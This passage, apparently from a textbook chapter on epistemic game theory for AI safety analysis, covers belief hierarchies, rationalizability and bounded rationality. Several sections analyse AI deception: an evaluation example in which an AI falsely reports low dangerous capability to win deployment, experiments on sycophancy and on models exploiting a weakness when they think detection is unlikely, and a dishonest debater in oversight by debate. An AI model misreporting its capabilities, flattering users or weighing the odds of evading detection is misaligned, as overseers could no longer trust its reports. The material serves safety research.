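Could both sets of beliefs come from one shared distribution? If *p* is a common prior over the models, it has to satisfy the *consistency condition*:

*p*(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) *p*(S) for every model S′ and every party i.

The left side is the prior probability of S′. The right side is the average probability that party i gives to S′ given its own information, with each model weighted by its prior probability. The two sides are equal whenever party i reaches its beliefs by updating *p*.

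Take the AI's beliefs and let S′ be the true model, Sᴴ. The AI gives Sᴴ a probability of zero whichever model is true, so

*p*(Sᴴ) = 0 × *p*(Sᴴ) + 0 × *p*(Sᴬ) = 0.

The remaining probability has to go to Sᴬ. A prior with *p*(Sᴬ) = 1 satisfies the equation for both parties, but it gives the true situation a probability of zero. The human is certain of Sᴴ, and updating can't raise a probability from zero to one. The factory operator who trusted every announcement ruled out a usable common prior in the same way.

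If the AI instead gives Sᴴ a small probability ε in both models, a common prior exists with *p*(Sᴴ) = ε, but as in the factory, we can't infer the real frequencies from this prior.

Foxabbott and colleagues cite a game theory textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir for the claim that beliefs with a common prior have measure zero among all possible beliefs, so a set of beliefs picked at random would almost never have one. This is a weak argument about real cases, because parties who have read the same documents and watched the same events do not form their beliefs at random. The evaluation example gives a better reason to drop the common prior, since a simple and plausible misunderstanding is enough to rule it out.

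### What each representation can express, and what it costs

| | Hypergame | Interactive POMDP | II-MAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties can disagree about | Who is playing, the actions and the preferences | The state of the world and the other agent's beliefs, goals and abilities | Any part of the game, including who observes what |
| Probabilities | Only in extended versions | Yes | Yes |
| Learning over time | The analyst has to add it | Built in | From observations within the diagram |
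| Main inputs | Lists of actions and rankings of outcomes | Rewards and probabilities for every model of the other agent | A diagram with utilities and probabilities for every subjective model |

According to Foxabbott and colleagues, II-MAIDs go further than interactive POMDPs because parties can disagree about the structure of the game itself, as well as about each other's types or models. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a frame in an interactive POMDP already gives the other agent its own actions, observations and rewards. For a safety analyst, the bigger advantage of an II-MAID is that S∗ keeps the analyst's model separate from everyone else's. But II-MAIDs are new, and the evidence for them so far consists of theorems and the hypothetical test above. That work does not show that they predict how real people or AI systems behave.

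A belief model usually takes a lot of computation because of its depth. Suppose the analyst has *m* candidate models of the operator. Each leaves *m* possibilities for how the operator sees the inspector, and each of those leaves *m* more. At depth *k* there are *m*^*k* chains of belief, so five models per level give 5 chains at depth 1, 25 at depth 2 and 125 at depth 3. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found the same growth in interactive POMDPs. With at most M models per level, solving an interactive POMDP of level *l* takes on the order of M^*l* times the work of solving an ordinary one.

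Modelling another agent takes more computation when that agent plans further ahead. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that in one solution method, the number of dimensions in an agent's belief grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

Researchers therefore use approximations. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, track a random sample of interactive states instead of all of them. Updating beliefs then takes less computation, but there are just as many plans to compare. Doshi and others also grouped models that were likely to lead to the same behaviour and kept a few representatives. *NestRL* (2026), on teams of humans and AI systems, replaces exact beliefs with a learned numerical summary of the interaction so far. The summary may help a system act well, but a reviewer cannot easily tell from it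 what the system thinks its partner believes.

An analyst working by hand can also merge models that lead to the same act. If five models of the operator lead to only two different acts, and the same is true at every level, the analyst needs 8 chains at depth 3 instead of 125. The merger is safe only for the decision at hand, because operators who close the guard for different reasons may react differently to a new bonus for output.

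A deep belief hierarchy takes much less work to write down when views repeat. The evaluation example has an infinite belief hierarchy but only two models, because every further view on the AI's side is another copy of Sᴬ.

A hypergame is a sensible first draft for most safety problems, since it needs only lists and rankings and often shows which disagreements matter. If the decision depends on probabilities, the analyst can develop the draft into an II-MAID. An interactive POMDP is worth the extra work when the parties watch each other and adapt over many turns.

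### Mistakes to look for

A missing action is hard to notice. If a party overlooks an action, the analyst should leave it out of that party's subjective game. *Hypergame Theory*, a 2015 review, describes how an opponent who knows of the action can outmanoeuvre that party. But an action that the analyst overlooks will be missing from every game in the model, even if some of the parties know of it.

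Suppose the factory fits the switch, and an operator tapes it down so that the press runs with the guard open. An analyst who lists only "guard open" and "guard closed" will predict that the press stops whenever the guard opens. People who use the press every day are more likely than the analyst to know about the tape.

Leaving an observation out of the game can do as much damage, because what a party sees before acting determines which plans it can make. An operator who cannot tell one kind of visit from another has two plans, to open the guard or to keep it closed. Suppose the inspector brings a stopwatch on visits to measure output and a gauge on visits to check the guard. An operator who sees the tool first has four plans, including closing the guard for the gauge and opening it for the stopwatch. Under that plan, the inspector finds the guard closed at every guard check, however the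 operator runs the press on other days. For each decision, the analyst should therefore list everything the party could have noticed by then, including things nobody meant to reveal.

The analyst may also credit a party with the analyst's own knowledge. Someone who knows that the visit is a guard check can easily assume the operator knows it too, and will then predict a closed guard. The inspector who called the operator reckless made this mistake. A reviewer can catch it by asking how the party came to hold each belief in its subjective game, whether by being told, seeing it, or working it out from something else they knew. If the only answer is that the belief is true, the analyst should move it from the party's game to the analyst's own.

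## Predicting choices that are rational by an agent's own beliefs

Once the analyst has written down how each party sees the game, they can start predicting what each party will do by assuming that it chooses a best response given its own beliefs. A party that does this is *subjectively rational*, whether its beliefs are true or false. The operator who opens the guard in front of an inspector is subjectively rational if the operator really believes that the inspector has come to count parts.

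### Expected utility by the party's own beliefs

Foxabbott and colleagues give a formula for II-MAIDs, the diagrams that record each party's model of the game. In slightly simplified notation, party i's subjective expected utility is

EU_i(π) = Σ_S P_i^S∗(S) × E_S(u_i | π).

Here π is a plan of action for every party, and S∗ is the objective model. P_i^S∗(S) is the probability that party i actually assigns to the subjective model S, and E_S(u_i | π) is i's average utility if S were true and everyone followed π. A subjectively rational party chooses its own part of π to maximize the sum. The objective model affects the sum only by determining what the party believes.

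The trusting operator assigns probability 1 to an output measurement, and so expects a utility of 3 from opening the guard and 1 from keeping it closed. On the day of a guard check, opening it actually yields a utility of 0. The analyst therefore needs one calculation using the party's beliefs to predict the act, and another using the analyst's own model to find its outcome.

In this text, a choice is subjectively rational if it maximises a party's expected utility by its own probabilities. The term has another meaning in decision theory. In a 2010 paper on people who hold several probability distributions at once, Itzhak Gilboa and three co-authors called a choice *objectively rational* if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Suppose an operator can say only that the chance of a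 guard check lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Opening the guard is better at 0.2 and worse at 0.7, so neither choice is objectively rational in their sense. Under their model, the subjectively rational choice is the one with the best worst case. Here that is keeping the guard closed, which has an expected utility of at least 1.2, compared with at least 0.9 for opening it. The trusting operator's decision to open the guard was subjectively rational in this text's sense, even though anyone with a copy of head office's orders could convince the operator that it was a mistake.

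### Rationalizability

The formula needs a plan for every party, so the analyst also has to settle what each party expects the others to do. One approach is to assume that everyone is rational and see what this rules out. Suppose that the inspector can also sign the form without visiting, and that the operator can switch off the press and sleep. With illustrative numbers for the new actions, the first inspection table becomes:

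| | Inspector checks the guard | Inspector measures output | Inspector signs without visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps the guard closed | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Operator opens the guard | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Operator sleeps | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

Signing without a visit gives the inspector a payoff of 0 whatever the operator does, while a guard check gives at least 1. A guard check therefore *strictly dominates* signing, meaning it does better against every choice the other party could make. No belief about the operator could make signing a best response, so a rational inspector never signs without visiting.

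Sleeping is the best choice for an operator who expects the inspector to stay away. But an operator who believes the inspector is rational expects a visit, and keeping the guard closed is better than sleeping for either kind of visit. The first deletion requires only that the inspector is rational. The second, the deletion of sleeping, also requires that the operator is rational and believes the inspector is rational. In larger games, each further round requires one more level of belief.

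Parties have *common belief in rationality* when everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational parties with this common belief choose only actions that survive repeated deletion. Conversely, rational parties with this common belief could choose any combination of the surviving actions. Theorists call these actions *rationalizable*, an idea that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed in 1984.

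In the factory, deletion stops after two rounds and leaves the four combinations of the original table. An operator may open the guard because they expect the inspector to measure the output. They may expect this because they think the inspector expects a closed guard, which would make sense if the inspector thinks the operator expects a guard check, and so on. An equally good chain of reasons leads to a closed guard. Common belief in rationality rules out sleeping, but the analyst still needs evidence about the operator's beliefs to predict whether the operator will open the guard.

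The list of rationalizable actions is still useful in safety work. If the worst action on it meets the safety target, the analyst does not need to know which one the party will choose. This limit is tighter than one that assumes a worst-case opponent, because it excludes harmful actions that would make no sense for the party. However, it fails if the party is less rational than the analyst assumed or has different goals.

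Deleting strictly dominated choices can also give wrong predictions if a party thinks its own choice influences the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation because each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A party that expects the other to match its choice may therefore rationally cooperate. Two copies of the same computer program might have good reason to expect this.

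With three or more parties, the analyst should allow each party to believe that the others' choices are correlated. For example, an operator may suspect that head office and the inspector coordinate. The encyclopedia describes a three-party game in which one action is a best response to a belief that the other two parties' choices are correlated, but never to a belief that they are independent. An analyst who assumed independence would wrongly delete that action.

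### Rationalizability when the parties see different games

Rationalizable actions are usually found by repeatedly deleting actions that can't be best responses from a single payoff table, which doesn't help if the parties have different tables in mind. *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (Sasaki, 2014) adapts rationalizability to hypergames, where each party can have its own view of the game. An action is *subjectively rationalizable* for a party if the party thinks it can be a best response to the others' choices, thinks that the others see those choices as best responses in turn, and so on down the belief hierarchy. The analyst therefore checks whether each choice is a best response in the game that the party thinks the chooser sees.

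*Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* also proves that the new concept gives the same answer as ordinary rationalizability under a condition called *inside common knowledge*. Roughly, the condition is that the party believes, perhaps wrongly, that one version of the game is common knowledge. The analyst can then do the deletions in that version's table and ignore the rest of the hierarchy.

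The novice at rock-paper-scissors who has never heard of scissors is a simple case. In the real game, all three actions are rationalizable. In the novice's game, paper strictly dominates rock, because paper beats rock and draws against paper, while rock draws against rock and loses to paper. Paper is therefore the novice's only subjectively rationalizable action. If the opponent then plays scissors, the novice loses, although neither player has reasoned badly.

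Hypergame theory also has its own equilibrium concept, the *hypergame Nash equilibrium*, which Trencsenyi and colleagues define as a combination of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every party's subjective game. This works when the parties' disagreements don't affect the result, but safety analysts usually worry about cases where they do. For example, scissors against paper cannot be such an equilibrium, because the novice's game does not include scissors.

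### Why Nash equilibrium can mislead

If both parties in a two-party game are rational and each correctly foresees what the other will do, they play a Nash equilibrium. Neither has to believe the other is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium, although people often assume it is both. Critics ask how parties who choose at the same time could come to foresee each other's choices. A shared history may explain it in some cases, for instance if the same inspector has visited the same operator every month for ten years. Correct foresight is much less likely when one party is wrong about what the game is.

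In Foxabbott and colleagues' evaluation example, the human's model, Sᴴ, is correct, but the AI is certain of a different model, Sᴬ, in which the human is testing for dangerous capability and sees only the report. The AI thinks the human is certain of Sᴬ too.

A party's plan in an II-MAID must specify what the party would do in every model, even one it thinks is impossible. The human is certain of Sᴴ, so what the human's plan specifies for Sᴬ doesn't affect the human's own expected utility. The plan can specify a coin toss in Sᴬ and still be a best response by the human's beliefs. But the AI is certain of Sᴬ, so it expects to face that coin toss.

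Suppose that in Sᴬ the human would toss a coin to decide on deployment, whatever the report. The AI then expects a utility of 0 from any report, so always reporting low, reporting honestly and always reporting high are all best responses. Each is part of some equilibrium, so an analyst who relied on the equilibrium concept could not predict what the AI will report.

If the AI believes that the human is rational, it has no reason to expect a coin toss. In Sᴬ, a human who knew that the AI always reports low would learn nothing from the report. Deploying would then be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 to the human, and refusing would be worth 0, so a rational human would always deploy.

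A stricter concept, *Bayesian equilibrium*, removes the coin toss by requiring best responses in every model in the set. Foxabbott and colleagues do not extend it to II-MAIDs, because it applies before chance has settled which beliefs the parties hold, and an II-MAID represents only what comes afterwards. It also would not give a single prediction, because Sᴬ has another equilibrium in which the AI always reports *high* and the human deploys only after a high report. This convention is strange, but neither side could gain by departing from it.

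### Solving the evaluation example level by level

Foxabbott and colleagues propose *recursive best response* instead. The analyst starts at the bottom of a finite belief hierarchy, where one party treats the other's behaviour as fixed, and finds that party's best response. This response becomes the fixed behaviour for the next level up. The analyst repeats the step until every party in the real game has a plan.

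For the evaluation, they assume that the AI thinks the human expects truthful reports. The solution then takes three steps:

| Step | Who chooses | What that party expects | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human as the AI imagines them, in Sᴬ | The AI reports truthfully | Deploy only after a report of low capability |
| 2 | The AI, in Sᴬ | The human deploys only after a report of low capability | Always report low |
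| 3 | The real human, in Sᴴ | The AI always reports low | Deploy only if the report is true |

In step 1, the imagined human takes every report at face value, and so expects a payoff of 1 from deploying after a low report, −5 from deploying after a high report, and 0 from refusing.

In step 2, the AI expects the human to deploy it every time if it always reports low, for a utility of 1. If it reports honestly, it expects the human to deploy it only when its capability is low, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. It therefore reports low even when its capability is high.

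In step 3, the real human foresees this and compares the report with the true capability. When capability is low, the report is true and the human deploys, but when it is high, the report is false and the human refuses in order to avoid the −5.

The AI expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, because the human turns it down whenever its capability is high. The human gets an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

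An analyst who assumed that the true game was common knowledge would instead predict that the AI always tells the truth, because it would know that the human rewards honesty and can check the report. The AI and the human would each get 1. In fact, the AI gives a false report whenever its capability is high. Its goal is the same in both calculations, since it only wants the human to deploy it.

Foxabbott and colleagues note that the outcome with the false reports is not a Nash equilibrium of either party's game. In Sᴴ the AI would do better to be honest, and in Sᴬ the human cannot see the capability, so cannot base the decision on it.

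The method's weak point is its starting assumption. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that truthful reporting may be the default expectation, and that the AI may think the human does not see it as an agent with its own aims. Both are plausible, but they are guesses. If the AI instead thought the human ignored reports, it would expect the human to always deploy and would have no reason to prefer one report to another.

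The analyst can also check one level deeper, where the AI thinks the human already expects it to report low every time. As calculated above, this human would still deploy after a low report, because 0.4 is better than 0, so reporting low remains a best response. But this result depends on high capability being rare. If its probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, deployment after an uninformative report would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, and a human who expected the AI always to report low would refuse to deploy. The analyst would then have to find out how many levels of beliefs the AI reasons through.

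The method also requires each party to allow for everything it might observe. An operator might be certain that the inspector will measure output, but then see the inspector take out a gauge for checking guards. The operator's model doesn't include that situation, so recursive best response gives no prediction until the analyst adds it.

### How a false belief survives

The AI in the example expects the human to deploy it every time, but on average the human refuses in one test out of ten. After enough tests the AI would have good reason to doubt its model of the human, so a prediction of the AI's choice that was right for the first test might be wrong for the fiftieth. Other false beliefs can last indefinitely, because the party holding them never does anything that would expose them.

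Suppose the inspector announces every guard check in advance. Operators close the guard for the visit, and the inspector wrongly concludes that they always keep it closed. Unannounced visits then look like a waste of effort, so the inspector never makes one and never sees anything that contradicts this belief.

Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each party chooses a best response given its beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the party observes while it keeps to that choice, but may be wrong about what would happen if it did something else. Sasaki and Kijima describe a similar idea for hypergames in *Preservation of Misperceptions*. They call a hypergame *stable* if playing it does not lead the parties to revise their views of the game, so their misperceptions remain.

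In a self-confirming equilibrium, the party's beliefs fit its observations exactly. Some parties keep a belief that does not fit their observations, because they cannot conceive of a better one. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced *Berk-Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe such parties. The party can choose only from a limited set of models, all of which may be false. It settles on the model that best fits the evidence its own actions produce, and those actions are a best response if that model is true.

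Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this idea to AI. Let Q(y|a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and let Q_θ(y|a) be its probability in the agent's model with parameter θ. They measure how wrong a model is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(θ, a) = Σ_y Q(y|a) ln[Q(y|a) / Q_θ(y|a)],

which is zero only if the model gives the right probability for every outcome. An action *a* is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to a belief that includes only the models with the smallest D(θ, a).

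The first application is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The agent either agrees with the user or corrects them, and each choice earns a reward with some probability. The agent's model has only one parameter, θ. In this model, agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ, so the two choices cannot both be likely to earn a reward.

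Suppose that agreeing in fact earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting earns one 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees concludes that θ, the chance that agreeing is rewarded, is 0.6. It infers that correcting would succeed only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects concludes that θ is 0.2, so it keeps correcting. Both behaviours are equilibria, although correcting earns a reward more often. If the true rates are instead 30% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, the agent keeps switching. While it agrees, it thinks correcting would succeed 70% of the time. Once it switches to correcting, it thinks agreeing would succeed 60% of the time, so it switches back.

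Under this model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour when correcting succeeds more than half the time and agreeing succeeds less than half the time. An agent that knew the true probabilities would be honest whenever honesty brought more reward. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough. But the threshold of one half comes from how they wrote the agent's model, and there is no independent evidence that chatbots think about users this way.

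### A theorem on deception and the believed risk of detection

Xu and colleagues' second application is deception. An agent can be honest, for a certain payoff V_H, or deceive. Successful deception brings a higher payoff, V_S, and detection brings a lower one, V_F. Deception is worth the risk if the agent believes that the probability of detection is below

p_crit = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

In their experiments the payoffs are 100 for successful deception, 10 for honesty and −100 for detection, so p_crit is 90/200, or 0.45.

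The agent can only hold beliefs about detection within a fixed range, from *l* to *h*. If it deceives, it sees how often detection follows, and its estimate moves to the point in the range closest to the truth. If it never deceives, it learns nothing, and any estimate in the range remains possible. The theorem covers the case in which the true probability of detection is above p_crit, so that honesty really is the better choice:

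- If *h* is below p_crit, the agent always deceives.
- If *l* is above p_crit, the agent is always honest.
- If p_crit lies between the two, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not. But deception can still recur, because an honest agent gets no evidence against an optimistic belief.

Suppose an agent cannot believe its risk of detection is above 10%, when the true risk is 80%. It gains 100 if its deception goes undetected and loses 100 if it is caught. It deceives, is caught most of the time, and raises its estimate as far as it can, to 10%. It then calculates the expected value of deception as 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 and keeps deceiving, although the true expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60.

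The proof is sound, but the result comes mostly from the assumption about the range. An agent that cannot believe a gamble is bad will obviously keep gambling. Xu and colleagues also go too far when they claim that the agent's beliefs matter *rather than* the size of the penalty, because the penalty is part of p_crit. If the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000, p_crit falls to 90/1,100, or about 0.08, and an agent with an estimate of 10% becomes honest, even though better detection would not deter it.

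The "deception" in the theorem is also a bet against a fixed probability. The agent's actions give nobody in the model a false belief, and nobody decides how closely to watch the agent. To use the theorem in an epistemic game, an analyst would have to add the overseer as a player.

### The experiments on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested both applications on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, without retraining any of the models. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions in all. Each trial lasted 50 rounds, and before each round the prompt listed what the model had done and earned in the last ten rounds. The researchers treated this record as the evidence from which the model forms its beliefs.

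In the sycophancy experiment, a user asserted something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. Xu and colleagues varied the probabilities of reward for honesty and for agreement over a 10 × 10 grid, with ten trials at each point. When honesty usually earned a reward and agreement usually did not, the median rate of sycophancy was close to zero in every model. Results varied widely between trials when both usually earned a reward, and the models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both usually went unrewarded.

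The theory predicts this pattern, but a much simpler rule would produce much of it. A model that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure would also stick to its choice when both actions usually succeed and keep switching when both usually fail, and it would not need any beliefs about users to do so. Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that knows the true rewards, which is a weak alternative explanation for the behaviour of a model that sees only ten rounds.

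In the deception experiment, the models chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, with the payoffs given above. The true probability of detection ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and there were ten trials for each model, probability and prompt. Xu and colleagues used three prompts to create the three ranges of belief, and measured how often the models exploited the weakness in the last 40% of rounds:

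| Prompt | What it told the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | It is a hacker, and the risk of detection is below 10% | Exploited nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain |
| Conflicted | Estimate the risk from experience, but keep the estimate between 10% and 60% | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop above 0.45 |
| Pessimistic | It is a cautious security researcher, and the risk is above 90% | Almost never exploited, even when detection was impossible |

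The results were similar in all six models. Xu and colleagues conclude that an AI system's safety depends more on its prior beliefs than on its environment, and that developers should build systems that cannot form optimistic beliefs about escaping detection.

The overconfident prompt also included the statement "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignored its failures was following its instructions. The experiment shows that the six models follow such instructions over 50 rounds, despite heavy losses. It does not show that a model has a limited range of beliefs when nobody has written one into its prompt, or that training produces one.

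The prompts also changed the models' goals, not just their beliefs. The pessimistic prompt told the model that safety was its highest priority. A model with that priority would report a weakness whatever the chance of detection, which would explain why the pessimistic models did so even when detection was impossible. A model cast as a hacker may likewise exploit a weakness because the role calls for it.

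The conflicted prompt comes closest to a fair test, since it asked the model to learn from experience. But the theory allows both actions to recur in this case, so almost any rate of exploitation would fit. A simpler explanation for the models that did not stop exploiting is that the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, so after ten reports in a row it no longer showed any earlier detection.

A better experiment would keep the role and the stated goal the same, change only the stated risk, and ask the model for its own estimate of the risk in every round. It could also vary the penalty. A model that believes the risk of detection is 10% and maximises expected utility should exploit the weakness when the penalty for detection is below 800 and report it when the penalty is higher. A model that is only playing a hacker would have no reason to change its behaviour at that point.

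## Modelling limited reasoning

A prediction based on best responses assumes that a party works out which action is best given its beliefs, and then takes it. People and AI systems often don't do this. *Bounded rationality* means a systematic departure from best response. Analysts model it by limiting how many steps of reasoning a party takes, adding noise to its choices, or limiting what it can compute.

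### Depth limits

In the game "guess two thirds of the average", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either. Repeating this reasoning leads down to 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium.

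In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, first-round guesses clustered near 37, not 0 (Teo, 2026, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*). *Level-k* models explain this by giving each player a fixed depth of reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. If level-0 players pick at random and average 50, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3.

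If the average guess is 37, the winning number is 24.7, and a level-2 player comes closest. A player who reasons all the way to 0 does hardly any better than one who picks 50, because the others have not reasoned that far. Players usually do best by reasoning one step further than everyone else.

A plain level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, players allow for a mixture of lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard version, in which the share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution,

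f(k) = τ^k e^(−τ) / k!,

where τ is the average level. A level-*k* player knows the relative shares of all the levels below *k*, but overlooks anyone at level *k* or above. With τ = 1, for example, a level-2 player thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1. The expected average is then 41.7, and the best guess is 27.8.

| Level | Share of players if τ = 1 | Guess in a plain level-k model | Guess in a cognitive hierarchy |
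|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 37% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 14.8 | 25.9 |

The average guess in this hierarchy is 37.8, close to Nagel's figure. But a level-k model with half the players at level 0, a quarter at level 1 and a quarter at level 3 gives 37.0, so the analyst cannot infer how deeply people reason from the average alone.

In the factory, depth has a less regular effect. Suppose that a level-0 operator keeps the guard closed out of habit, and a level-0 inspector measures output, as head office announced. With the payoffs from the first inspection table, operators behave as follows:

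| Operator's level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |

The level-1 operator believes the announcement. The level-2 operator expects an inspector who trusts the operator's good habits and so measures output. The level-3 operator expects an inspector who expects the guard to be open and will check it. Training operators to reason one level further could therefore make the press safer or more dangerous, depending on the level they started at.

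The pattern also makes depth hard to measure, since an open guard could mean level 1, 2 or 5. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, call a game *level-k distinguishable* if every level up to some maximum leads to a different action. They point out that a negotiation game used in earlier tests of language models fails this condition, because if a level-0 player claims some of the items, the level-1 player claims the rest, and the level-2 player makes the same claim as level 0.

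A reviewer should also ask what "level 0" means in a given model. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) applies a cognitive hierarchy to a cyber-defence game between a human and an automated attacker. The attacker learns from experience which moves work, but the model places it at level 0 because it does not reason about the defender's strategy. The model defines the human defender as level 1. *Bounded Reasoning* states that these levels are an assumption about who is more sophisticated, and that the recorded moves do not show anyone reasoning at level 1.

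Adversarial risk analysis can use the same idea for one side only. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2020) advise a bidder who needs a probability for each bid a rival might make. They derive these probabilities first for a rival who does not think strategically, and then for a level-k thinker.

### Noisy choice

Level-k players always carry out their best response, but real people slip, get distracted or misjudge a close call. The *logit* rule makes better options more likely without making them certain:

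P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action *a* by the party's own beliefs, and the sum runs over all the actions available. The number λ measures how precisely the party chooses. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the party comes closer and closer to a best response.

With only two actions, the probability depends on λ and the difference in utility between them. Suppose one of them is harmful:

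| To the party, the harmful act is worth | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 less than the alternative | 11.9% | 0.25% |
| 2 more than the alternative | 88.1% | 99.75% |

Greater rationality cuts the risk almost fiftyfold if the party would rather not do harm, because the danger then comes from mistakes. If the party prefers the harmful act, greater rationality raises the risk by removing mistakes that would occasionally prevent it. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the party's goals and on what it believes the act will bring. In the first inspection table, opening the guard is worth 2 less than closing it to an operator who is certain of a guard check, and 2 more to one who is certain of an output measurement. An analyst who assumes perfect rationality as a precaution will underestimate the risk from the operator who is certain of a guard check.

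The parameter λ is easy to misuse because it only has meaning relative to the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling λ. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimated λ for language models in a bluffing game, but its utility formula included a bonus for bluffing that the real game did not award. The estimation also treated each round as independent, although players learn between rounds. For these reasons, the paper does not compare its values of λ with those for humans.

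The predicted probabilities also depend on how the analyst lists the actions, even when nothing in the factory changes. Suppose the analyst splits "open the guard" into "open it halfway" and "open it fully", each worth 2 less than keeping it closed. At λ = 1, the total probability of an open guard rises from 11.9% to 21.3%.

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every party follows the logit rule, and every party's expectations match the others' noisy behaviour. *Quantal* here just means that choice probabilities vary smoothly with utility. For the first inspection table, solving the two logit equations together gives:

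| λ | Operator opens the guard | Inspector checks the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 28% | 58% |
| No noise (Nash equilibrium) | 25% | 50% |

This model allows for mistakes in choosing, but not for mistaken beliefs about what the other party does. Its prediction for an operator who trusts a false announcement would be as wrong as the Nash equilibrium's. To model that operator, the analyst should put the operator's own expectations into the logit rule instead of solving for an equilibrium.

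A model can also combine noise with limited depth. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) describes a *quantal cognitive hierarchy*, in which players reason to different depths and choose noisily at every depth. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) makes λ proportional to depth, so that deeper thinkers are also more precise. This leaves the analyst one fewer parameter to estimate, but the model cannot represent a party that thinks several steps ahead and then acts carelessly.

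### Computational limits

Another approach still has the party choose its best response, but only from the strategies it can compute with the time and machinery it has. In complexity theory, the study of how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, a strategy usually counts as feasible if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

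These limits matter in *debate*, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that much alignment research, including 2023 work on debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, models limited reasoning in this way.

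Suppose a dishonest debater multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, shows everyone the product, and falsely claims that neither prime ends in a 7. An opponent with unlimited computation would find the primes and expose the lie, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with ordinary computers. An analyst who assumed perfectly rational debaters would therefore wrongly conclude that this lie always loses. The danger comes from the limits of the honest debater, who is supposed to protect the judge. AISI accordingly suggests studying cases in which both sides have limits but the overseer's are much tighter.

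More computing power never makes a party worse off by its own judgement, as long as everyone else's behaviour stays the same, because the party can still use any strategy it could compute before. This result does not rule out harm to others. The approach is also of little use for judging what a particular system can do at a particular time, because complexity theory mostly describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and a slow method may still be fast enough for a small problem.

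Instead of a fixed budget, the analyst can attach a price to thinking. In the model that Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, develops, an agent weighs utility against the mental cost of departing from its prior beliefs and habits. For a single choice, a common way to write this trade-off leads to a version of the logit rule,

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) exp(λU(a)),

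where P₀(a) is how often the party does *a* out of habit. Take an operator who habitually opens the guard 5% of the time, and for whom opening it is now worth 2 more than closing it. At λ = 1 the operator opens it 28% of the time, compared with 88.1% for someone with no habit either way. At λ = 3 the figure is 95.5%. A good habit therefore protects the press only while the operator isn't thinking very hard about the alternatives.

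### How rational language models think others are

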